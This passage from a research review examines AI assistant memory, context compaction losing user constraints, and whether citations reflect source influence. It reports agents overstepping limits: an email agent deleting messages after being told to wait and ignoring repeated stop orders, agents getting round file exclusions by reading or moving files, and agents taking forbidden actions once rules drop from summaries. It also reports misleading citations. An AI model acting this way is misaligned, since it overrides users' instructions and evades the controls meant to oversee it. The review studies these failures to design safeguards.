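According to GitLab's current documentation, people with the Maintainer or Owner role can set exclusions, and users can keep an open file out of the context by closing it. The documentation also lists which kinds of material Duo can always use, which depend on the page or file a person has open, and which require an explicit mention. That is more than most services disclose, but it doesn't identify the files Duo used for a particular answer.

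The exclusions work for ordinary chat and code suggestions, where GitLab's software controls which files Duo reads. When an agent runs, they are "best-effort only", because the agent has other ways to reach a file. It can run a command that reads the file directly, which the exclusions don't block. With the right permissions, it can move an excluded file to an allowed folder and open it there. On some computers, changing the capitalization of a file's path is enough to bypass the exclusion. An administrator who wants to keep a file out of an agent's context therefore also has to restrict the agent's tools and permissions.

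### What users ask for

People who depend on an AI assistant's memory want the assistant to use a remembered fact only when it applies. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. Seven welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their needs again, which can determine whether someone who types slowly can use the assistant.

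But assistants also used remembered facts where they didn't apply. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own. Assistants also mixed separate parts of a person's life. One rejected a restaurant for a dinner with a friend because it didn't fit a diet mentioned in another conversation.

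Even with memory, the assistant also did not always use a fact when it mattered. One participant had told the assistant about their muscular dystrophy, but when they said they felt unwell, it advised them to take a walk.

The interviewer suggested letting users choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it. Four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One said they could not predict when a fact would be relevant, beyond a few clear cases such as keeping their diet out of their business account. This participant instead used separate accounts and assistants for different parts of their life.

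A visible record of what the assistant stores, and of where the information in an answer came from, was more popular. All five people who discussed such a record liked the idea, though none had used one. One wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was drawing on and why it was bringing it up now. Another said they might share more if they could see what the system would save. That would be a benefit if the record were complete, but an incomplete one could encourage people to disclose things on the false assumption that it shows everything saved.

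A small 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy*, also supports making memory visible. As cited by Xu and colleagues, it found that memory lowered people's assessments of a chatbot when they could not see the memory and improved them when they could. This supports visible memory mainly as something people like, since thinking better of a chatbot does not mean understanding it better.

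Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about things they had told an AI system and later wanted it to forget. The 179 incidents fell into 15 categories. Some, such as health and money, are commonly considered sensitive, but others are harder to find on any company's list of sensitive topics, including loneliness, low self-esteem, and a job search kept from an employer. Many people had shared these things because they needed help with them, so advice to share less would not have served them well.

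The researchers then gave 15 people a test assistant with ordinary memory controls and a scenario in which they did not want it to keep something. Only three found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant told it to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to test it. The assistant said it did not remember, but the number was still on the screen, and the participant did not believe the assistant. People might do better with a product they know than with this prototype, but these participants all used AI at least weekly.

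The same people also tried Fence, the researchers' alternative. Users select categories once, and Fence keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory, though the model can still use the information within that conversation. By default it protects all 15 categories. A banner names the category that triggered the protection and lets the user make an exception. Twelve of the 15 participants found its memory behaviour easier to understand than that of the ordinary controls, and they rated it more usable and trustworthy overall. The reduction in mental effort was not statistically significant.

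Xu and colleagues conclude that protection did not make the assistant less useful to participants, but their test could hardly have detected a loss of usefulness. Every participant worked from a scenario in which they wanted the information forgotten, and nobody used Fence long enough to miss something it had not kept.

Fence also depends on a model to recognise the categories. On 1,300 test messages, the model found 82% of the labels that human reviewers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Even correct labels could exclude context that users want. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, and that excluding a whole conversation because of one remark could discard months of unrelated work.

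## What is lost when the system shortens the context?

Users can influence what a service carries from one conversation to the next through memory settings, but they have much less say in what it discards when it compacts a single long conversation, usually into a summary. Compaction usually keeps the user's goal but often drops instructions about how to pursue it, such as "don't send it until I have read it".

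### From trigger to next turn

The software counts tokens as the session grows and starts compaction when the history reaches a set fraction of the context window. That fraction is usually 90–95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The software sends the history to a model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, which then replaces the history. On the next turn, the model receives the system prompt, the summary and an instruction or message to continue from.

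OpenAI's programming agent Codex follows these steps, as Tirmazi and colleagues describe. Google's Gemini CLI does much the same, while Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool results. The full transcript often stays in storage, but the agent no longer works from it. At the next compaction, the model summarises the previous summary and everything since, so a detail left out of one summary will normally be missing from later ones. Codex warns its users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

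In *Lost in Context Compaction*, compaction shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, mostly to between 350 and 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were about as short.

The model also has to write the summary before it knows what the user will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses.

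### Why not keep everything?

Compaction is unavoidable once a session outgrows the window, but cost is one reason to do it sooner. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

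Software could write a new summary from the stored transcript for every request, which would at least stop losses from accumulating. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

Models also use very long inputs less well, so shortening the context can improve their work. Belcak and colleagues report that leading models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when software compacts their context often. Salle and colleagues found that two models with million-token windows scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or 380,000.

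But Salle and colleagues argue that such tests are unusually favorable to compaction, because the goal never changes and the agent saves its progress in files it can reread. An instruction that a user gives in the middle of a conversation may exist only in the context.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox. It had worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

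The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, and to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The Daily Star reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

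Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page also attributes this explanation to her. It is plausible, but it explains only why the deletions began. Her orders to stop came later, so the same compaction can't have removed them. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its run of commands, or the model may have received them and carried on.

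OpenClaw's instructions for summaries may not help. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reprints a version that tells the model to rework the previous summary and prune "stale, duplicate, or superseded details". A request to wait, given long ago and obeyed ever since, could easily look stale. Yue's agent may have used a different version.

### The same request, a hundred times

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues set up a similar case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a mailbox of 460 emails. A scripted user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The software compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. The scripted user then said "Keep going" or something similar, which did not authorise the model to act.

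The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. When the script repeated the instruction in its first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. The summary prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a section for any constraints the user mentioned, but the summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

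The hundred sessions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 20 compacted histories, each continued with five different phrases. No session went past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the agent might have become more likely to delete late in the job even without compaction. The sessions with the repeated instruction partly address this concern, because they started from the same summaries and mailboxes, and the one added sentence more than halved the number with deletions.

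The 13 remaining failures show that an agent can fail to follow an instruction even when it is in the context. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting emails, and eventually deleted eight.

### Measuring what a rule still does

"Don't act until I tell you to" is a *side constraint*, a user's standing instruction about how a task may be done. If the constraint disappears, the agent's goal is unchanged, so the agent can continue without any sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 such constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and research, and used three methods to measure what remained after compaction.

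*Retention* is the share of summaries that still contain the constraint, even in other words. *Compliance* is the share of cases in which the model then behaves as the constraint requires. In the compliance test, the model received a new request and two possible responses. For instance, if the user had asked to see drafts before they were sent, the request might be to email Sarah, and the model had to choose between showing the draft and sending it.

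A model can choose correctly by habit or luck, so they also calculated *effective retention*:

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

c_comp is compliance after compaction. The baseline, c_full, is compliance when the model has the full history but the user never stated the constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is compliance when the constraint appears after the summary, immediately before the new request.

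Suppose the model complies 60% of the time after compaction, 50% of the time when it never sees the constraint, and 95% of the time when the constraint is intact in its context. Effective retention is then (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.22. Compaction preserved only about 22% of the improvement in compliance that the constraint could have made.

The tested methods retained 17% of the inserted constraints on average, but results varied widely. Two methods that write no summary (one keeps the last five turns, the other deletes less informative words) retained almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, retained 98% in research histories and 6.7% in chat histories with the same prompt. The chat histories were probably too hard a test, since the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations to make each 100,000-token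 history. A constraint from the first conversation might reasonably have looked out of date by the last.

They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in requests for software changes on GitHub. No method retained more than 28.6% of them, although this test did not include GPT-5.4-mini. The model still chose the compliant response 80–86% of the time, presumably because many of the constraints required things it would have done anyway.

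### A long history also weakens a rule

Leaving the history uncompacted didn't solve the problem. gpt-oss-120b complied with the constraint in only 59–71% of cases when it was in an uncompacted history, compared with more than 93% when it came last. For the tool-use histories, the same formula gives the uncompacted history a score of about 0.36, while the best open-weight summariser scored 0.28. By that measure, the constraint had lost most of its effect before compaction.

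A second test by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They took six of the constraints and let the model write its own responses and tool requests. The model complied in 73% of cases with the full history, 32% after compaction and 28% when the user had never stated the constraint. That gives scores of about 0.63 for the full history and 0.06 after compaction. I expect this test to be the better guide because it is closer to what an agent really does, but it covers only six constraints.

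### How often do summaries drop rules?

Results from stronger models and real sessions are better than 17%. Salle and colleagues found 269 instructions that users had given before Claude Code compacted the history in 44 real programming sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. But more than a third of the instructions described features to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those. They lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction like "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation, whereas a requested feature also leaves traces in the code.

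Models differ a great deal in how many rules their summaries omit. In one test by Salle and colleagues, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the old version in new code. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of these three rules per summary, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Newer models may well do better.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested instruction files from 20 real agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five, although it was prompted to keep them all word for word. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, because the researchers cut off any text over the length limit before scoring. A working agent could also reread its instruction file.

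The length of the summary matters too. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a single rule, such as a spending limit, and varied how many words the summary could contain.

| Study | Text that the model shortened | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Context Compaction* | Long histories with inserted constraints | 17% on average, ranging from 0% to 98% |
| *Lost in Context Compaction* | Programming histories with people's own constraints | 28.6% at best |
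| Salle and colleagues | Real programming sessions | 81% of all instructions, about 64% of those on how to work or what to leave alone |
| Salle and colleagues | Attempts to rebuild a program under three rules | About 69% after one compaction, 36% after ten |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Instruction files | 53% after one compaction, 10% after five |
| Chen | Sessions with one rule | 88% with a 300-word limit, 23% with a 15-word limit |

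These figures don't combine into a single rate, but all of the studies found substantial losses, and the losses grew wherever researchers compacted repeatedly.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens when a summary drops a rule. Their agents worked in simulated workplaces where a forbidden action was available, but so was a permitted way to reach the goal. One agent, for example, had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software, but wait for approval before restoring it. None of 100 runs broke the limits on the agent's actions when the summary kept them, compared with 87% of runs when the summary omitted them.

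The experimenters removed the limits deliberately, so the 87% measures the effect of losing them, not how often they are lost. They also ran this comparison in four settings that had already produced many violations. Across the full set of ten settings from which they chose the four, the figure was 62%.

Chen let the summarising model choose what to keep. Seven models never broke a rule that they could see in the full context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. Chen had three other models judge whether the rule had survived compaction in 81 runs. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it had survived, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. The violation rate was 47% among agents that had never received the rule, so agents that lost it behaved almost as if they had never received it.

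Violations rose much more for rules that a model could not have known without being told. They rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not destroying a company's live database.

It also mattered who supplied the rule. Chen put the same rules in different parts of the context and found that violations did not increase when the rules were in the system prompt, which the software kept whole. Violations rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user's standing instruction and by 45 when they were in a memory entry. Compaction can therefore shift control towards the deployer, whose instructions are sent in full with every call, while the user's instructions stay in the context only if a model repeats them.

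### Keeping the rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarising model to preserve every constraint. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the chat histories, retention rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

Storing constraints separately worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint into a list, which the software added after every summary. Retention was 90–95% across the three kinds of history, and compliance was 93–96%. Chen tested a similar method, which added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main experiment. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so the method didn't make them too cautious.

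But the small model has to recognise a constraint before it can record it. Wang and colleagues told it to record only instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to skip instructions for the current task. Yue's request to wait concerned one inbox, so the model might have skipped it. Safety rules can also be phrased as plain facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of such rules, but 90% when asked whether leaving out the sentence would make an action unsafe.

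A list of constraints also needs a way to remove them. The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe adds constraints and filters out duplicates, but has no step for removing constraints that the user withdraws. If the user later says "go ahead and delete them", the instruction to wait would still be on the list. Letting users see and edit the list would help.

### Compacting earlier

Shorter histories are easier to summarise faithfully. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, while no open-weight model retained more than 36% at 100,000.

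However, compacting earlier also means compacting more often. If software compacts every 10,000 tokens, a constraint has to survive about ten summaries in a 100,000-token session. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, and those chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of surviving all ten, which is no better than its chance of surviving one late compaction. Real losses won't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Wang and colleagues did not test whole sessions, but the estimate suggests that compacting earlier helps little unless something else protects the constraints.

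### Showing the user the summary

A summary of 350 to 860 tokens is about 260 to 650 words, which a user could read in a few minutes. Since the user wrote the instructions, they would also be the best person to spot a missing one, but they would have to remember it, perhaps hours later, while reading a text that otherwise describes the work correctly. A short list of the instructions still in force would be easier to check.

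Timing is a bigger difficulty. Compaction often happens while the agent is working alone, so the software would have to pause until the user had read the summary. Some of the agents that Salle and colleagues tested compacted 15 to 28 times in a single run. Few people would read 28 summaries carefully, and pausing for each would defeat the purpose of letting the agent work alone.

Keeping the old history in a file that the agent can search doesn't replace the user's check. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no improvement in task scores. The file could still help an agent recover a detail when the shortened context shows that something is missing, but if no trace of an instruction remains, nothing prompts the agent to search for it.

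### Enforcing approval in software

The most dependable way to protect an inbox is to make the delete function wait for the user's approval, whatever the summary left out. This would have protected Yue's emails even if her explanation of the cause is wrong. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, no agent crossed a limit when the software gave it no way to carry out the forbidden action.

As with GitLab's exclusions, the agent may be able to get the same result another way. Yue's agent was running general commands on a computer, so a lock on one delete button might not have stopped it. Hundreds of separate approval requests would also be too many for people to manage, and if they approve every deletion at once, they need a list clear enough to spot the one email that should stay.

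A program can block an email until the user approves it, but many side constraints don't involve an action that software can block. For example, a program can't easily tell whether the agent consulted a primary source or left out something the user wanted kept private. For these constraints, the user still depends on the instruction reaching the model and on the model following it.

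## Does a list of sources show what shaped the answer?

The source lists that many assistants put under their answers don't reliably show which documents mattered. They include only the documents the model cited and leave out those the search missed. A citation also doesn't establish that the model used the document.

### Five sets of documents

Suppose the mailbox in the email example holds 165 messages. The assistant answers "Nobody has objected" and links to two of them. Those two links are the result of several stages of selection, and the emails that shaped the answer may be different ones.

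| Set | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Available: what the system could have found | All 165 emails |
| Retrieved: what the search returned | The 25 newest |
| In context: what the model received | 22 emails in full, and the opening lines of three long threads |
| Cited: what the answer links to | Two emails from colleagues who accept Thursday |
| Influential: what affected the answer | One of those two, and an uncited email in which a manager calls the move settled |

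An objection in the 26th email is available, but the search doesn't return it. The search retrieves a long thread with another objection at the bottom, but the software cuts off that objection before the model receives the text. The manager's email is in the context and affects the answer, but the answer doesn't cite it. One of the two cited emails makes no difference to the answer.

An answer can also depend on things that no search returned, such as the system prompt, memories, and knowledge from training, which isn't in the context.

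A link normally leads to the original document even if the model received only a summary, so the difference between retrieved text and text in the context is easy to overlook. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) tested software that summarised retrieved passages down to about 8% of their length. The citations scored 0.86 for precision (roughly, the share that support the statements they are attached to) when checked against the summaries, but 0.12 against the original passages. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the same model traced the summaries back to the originals and scored the citations, and no human independently checked its work.

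A cited source can support a statement without having influenced it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system. A reader can catch an unsupported statement by opening the source, but if the source does support the statement, reading it won't show whether the model relied on that source.

### Measuring influence by removal

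The usual way to measure a document's influence is to remove it and see how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. This doesn't require a new answer. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can give it the reduced context together with the original answer and read off the probability of each token in that answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer *R* to a question *Q* with context *C*, the influence of document *i* is

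log p(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *i*, *Q*).

A document's influence is about 2.2 if removing it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, but only about 0.02 if the probability falls to 0.88.

Removing each item in turn, known as *leave-one-out*, takes one run of the model per item, which is slow for a context of hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a widely used alternative that removes many items at once:

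1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, with each sentence as likely to go as to stay, and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with different selections.
4. Convert each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each sentence that stayed. The weights are the influence scores.

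ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a method that sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why 32 random removals were enough for one context of 98 sentences. In tests with two small models on question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 removals generally did at least as well as leave-one-out and several other methods.

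ContextCite looks for the parts of the context that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while ContextCite can point to the misread sentence. In cases where a malicious instruction planted in a document had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

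Later methods mostly still rely on removal but calculate the scores differently. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares the model's probabilities with and without each sentence, so it doesn't need to fit a formula. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, and SelfCite uses removal tests to reward models for better citations during training.

### Two passages that state the same fact

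Leave-one-out fails when the context repeats information. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and two retrieved passages, A and B, both give the year as 1998.

| Passages in the context | Probability of "1998" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either passage A or passage B alone lowers the probability by 0.02. Leave-one-out would therefore rate both as unimportant, although removing them together lowers it by 0.80.

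Random removals avoid this mistake because some of them take out both passages. A adds 0.02 when B is present and 0.78 when B is absent, an average of 0.40. The same goes for B, so the two scores add up to the full 0.80. (ContextCite works with log-odds, but it would also divide the credit equally.)

The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, gives the same result here. It averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses it to decide which passages to keep, and gives an example of leave-one-out failing on redundant text.

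The two approaches diverge when there are more copies. Suppose four passages give the year, and any one of them is enough to keep the probability at about 0.90. A passage matters only when the other three are missing, which happens in one of eight random removals. Its average effect is about 0.10, so the four scores add up to only 0.40. The Shapley value gives each passage 0.20, and the total is still 0.80. Random removal can therefore make a fact look less influential because the context repeats it often.

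Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long reports, papers and slide decks in which human annotators had marked where the answers appeared. For about a fifth of the questions, a required fact also appeared outside the marked places, and corrections from human reviewers raised the estimate to about a third. Among questions on financial reports, the share was 54%.

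They then gave four models six pages at a time and covered the marked passage with a grey box (or removed its text, for a model that reads only text). When the pages contained a copy, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When the researchers covered every copy they knew of, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, the marked passage would have appeared unnecessary under the usual test, even though the answer depended on the fact in it. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, from cases chosen because they contained copies, but the effect was large for all four models.

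Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these pages. When a copy was present, marked passages scored about a third as high as they did when there was no copy. A display that showed only high-scoring passages could therefore omit all the copies.

One remedy is to have a model look for copies and remove them all at once. This worked fairly well in tests, lowering the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% for three of the models, though the software found only about half of the pages with copies.

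Even a perfect version couldn't determine which copy the model used. That matters when one copy is more reliable than the other, for example if one is in a company's press release and the other is in an independent audit.

### Answers from memory, with a citation attached

A document can also score low because the model had already learned the fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them contexts that mixed passages from that collection with passages not used in that training. They adapted four influence methods, including ContextCite, to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant, that another passage repeated it, or that the model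 would have given the same answer without it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact instead of removing it. They gave a model a question with five retrieved passages and found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had followed the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

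When researchers changed the Seljuk Empire's founding date to 1866 in the passages they gave the model, it still gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of those passages. When they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The iPhone answer is false, but its citation correctly shows where the date came from.

In a test of six open-weight models with 800 questions each, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory, depending on the model. Among the five models from one family, the share generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, but a mid-sized model from another family had the highest rate.

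These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. A model that rejects a passage dating the iPhone to 1967 is showing good judgement, but the test counts this as answering from memory. When the date moved by two to five years, the rates for the two models tested were 4.6% and 8.5%, compared with 8.2% and 13.3% under the standard changes of 18 to 40 years. The smaller changes are probably the better guide to ordinary use. An earlier version of the test left the true date in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

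In the four largest models, 89–100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so users could not rely on citations to tell which claims came from memory. This can mislead a user whenever a document is newer than the model's training. If a company changed its refund period last month, a model could give the old period from memory and cite the page with the new one.

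Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to detect such claims without changing the documents. They measured detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim averaged 0.51. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.507.

They argue that checking whether a cited passage supports an answer cannot work in principle, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The argument is good for unaltered documents, where the cited passage often does contain the right date. It doesn't explain their experimental result, because the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory. A better checker should have detected that a passage with 1866 doesn't support 1037.

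The paper's own detector compares how uncertain the model is about the date with and without the passages. If the passages barely reduce that uncertainty, the date probably came from the model's memory. The detector averaged 0.79, sharing the best result with a close variant, but this version was told which number to examine. When it had to check every number in the answer, its score on one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

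Even with that help, the detector wasn't accurate enough to justify putting warnings on answers. Since most claims came from the passages, most of its warnings would have been false alarms. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. If missing a claim from memory is three times as bad as a false alarm, warnings would have reduced total harm by 32% for the largest model, but by less than 8% for each of the others.

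The detector measures the model's existing knowledge, which is different from the information it used in its answer. One model could produce the original date without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. The researchers consider separating knowledge from use an open problem. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the rates for today's leading models could be quite different.

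The largest model's answers did sometimes include a warning that would tell a user more than the citation. In about a quarter of its cases, the answer gave both the false date from the passages and the date the model had learned in training, with a note that the source looked wrong.

### How a few words can move a citation

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how a model decides which passage to cite. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from this answer to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

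The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. The planted words moved these citations, so matching words can determine what a model cites. But the original citations may still have been right, so Khan and Bhuyan go further than their test supports when they describe roughly one in seven of the Wikipedia citations as unfaithful.

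### Cited and influential sources in ProvenAI

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that compares the documents an answer cites with the documents that influenced it. The system removes each retrieved document in turn, generates a new answer and sorts the document into one of four groups: cited and influential, cited but with little influence, influential but uncited, or neither.

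The system correctly answered 53.53% of 7,405 questions that require information from more than one document. Its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the documents the benchmark lists as necessary. The system often cited the right documents and still gave a wrong answer, so good citations are not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

The researchers turned off the influence measurement for the full run to save computing time, so these figures don't include it. Their evidence about influence comes from one example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. According to the removal test, one of those two had little influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents were influential.

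That example is weak evidence for a gap between citation and influence. ProvenAI scores influence by how much the wording and citations change when a document is removed. It usually sets the threshold at the median score, so at least half of the documents count as influential however small the differences are. The average score here was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been at least about 0.65. Removing any document changed most of the text or the citations, perhaps because the model phrased its explanation differently each time. Testing whether the answer changed from "yes" to "no" would be more informative.

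### What the search never found

Removal tests can only assess what was in the context. To learn whether a missing email would have changed the answer, someone would have to find it, add it and ask again.

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured omissions by comparing research agents with human experts. They collected 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research, which together cited 3,815 papers. They gave seven agents the same topics and counted how many of those papers each agent found. The best, OpenAI's research agent based on its o3 model, found 20.92%. On average, it listed about 35 papers per topic, and 11 of them were among the 53 the experts had cited.

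A reader might check all 35 papers, find every one real and relevant, and still not learn that 42 others were missing, because the list doesn't show how thorough the search was.

The 21% figure doesn't measure how much important work the agent missed, because experts choose different papers and a useful survey can leave out many that another survey cites. The count also covers only papers in the agent's final output, so some of the missing ones may have turned up in its searches and been left out later. The agent's average over three runs was lower, at about 18%.

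The researchers ran the original tests in late 2025 and later tried three newer models with web search. The highest share rose only to 25.14%, and that model listed 171 papers per topic, of which the experts had cited 8%. In the re-test, then, a reader could get a more complete list only by sorting through many more papers. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

### What a fuller display could show

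A system could give readers a better chance of noticing omissions by showing its searches, the results it didn't open, and the documents it opened but didn't cite. Suppose a research agent runs 20 searches that return ten different results each, opens 40 of the 200 results and cites 15. The reading times below assume 240 words a minute, eight words per query and 12 per title.

| What the display adds | What a reader might notice | Cost to the reader |
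|---|---|---|
| The 20 search queries | A missing term or an overly narrow search | Under a minute |
| Titles of the 160 unopened results | An important document that the agent passed over | About eight minutes |
| The 25 documents opened but not cited | Evidence against the answer | Possibly hours |
| Influence scores | An uncited source that affected the answer | Little reading, but the scores are hard to interpret |

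The queries are the most useful thing to show for the effort involved. Someone who knows the subject can often see that a search used the wrong words, even without knowing which documents it missed. In the email example, a search for "Thursday" would miss a colleague's message that said "I can't do the new date." A count of what the assistant left unread works for a mailbox but is less useful on the web, where it covers only what the search engine returned.

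Software can record queries, results and opened documents as they happen, so this part of the display doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. Reasons for rejecting a result are less reliable. If the model writes them afterwards, they may sound plausible but have had nothing to do with the choice, just as a cited source may have had nothing to do with the answer.

A display could also explain how a source supports each sentence. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to link its sentences to source sentences and label each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. This helps readers decide what to check, since an inference needs more scrutiny than a quotation. However, the models they tested were much worse at identifying inferences, where readers most need the help. The answers in their dataset have about eight links each, so checking every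 one would still take several minutes. A model could also correctly label how a source supports a sentence without having used that source.

Influence scores need much more computing. The email assistant's context is 30,000 tokens, and 32 random removals would leave about 15,000 tokens each time, so explaining one answer would mean processing about 480,000 tokens. The scores also require the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, with and without the documents. Abbas and colleagues point out that these probabilities aren't available for the leading commercial models, so outsiders can't run such tests on the systems most people use.

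Faizan and Alharthi warn that users may take detailed traces as proof that an answer is correct, and so trust it too much. Influence scores carry this risk in particular. A reader who sees a score of 0.02 beside a passage will probably conclude that the passage didn't matter, but the score may be low because the model had a second copy of the same fact.

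## Do people check sources, and do source displays improve their judgment?

Sources can help readers catch mistakes only if readers look at them, and in experiments most people look at few or none. The sources still affect these people, because links tend to make an answer seem more trustworthy. Some displays, especially those that mark doubtful claims, also help people reject wrong answers.

### How often people look

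In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions on any subject. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the user hovered over it, and the researchers counted hovering as checking the citation.

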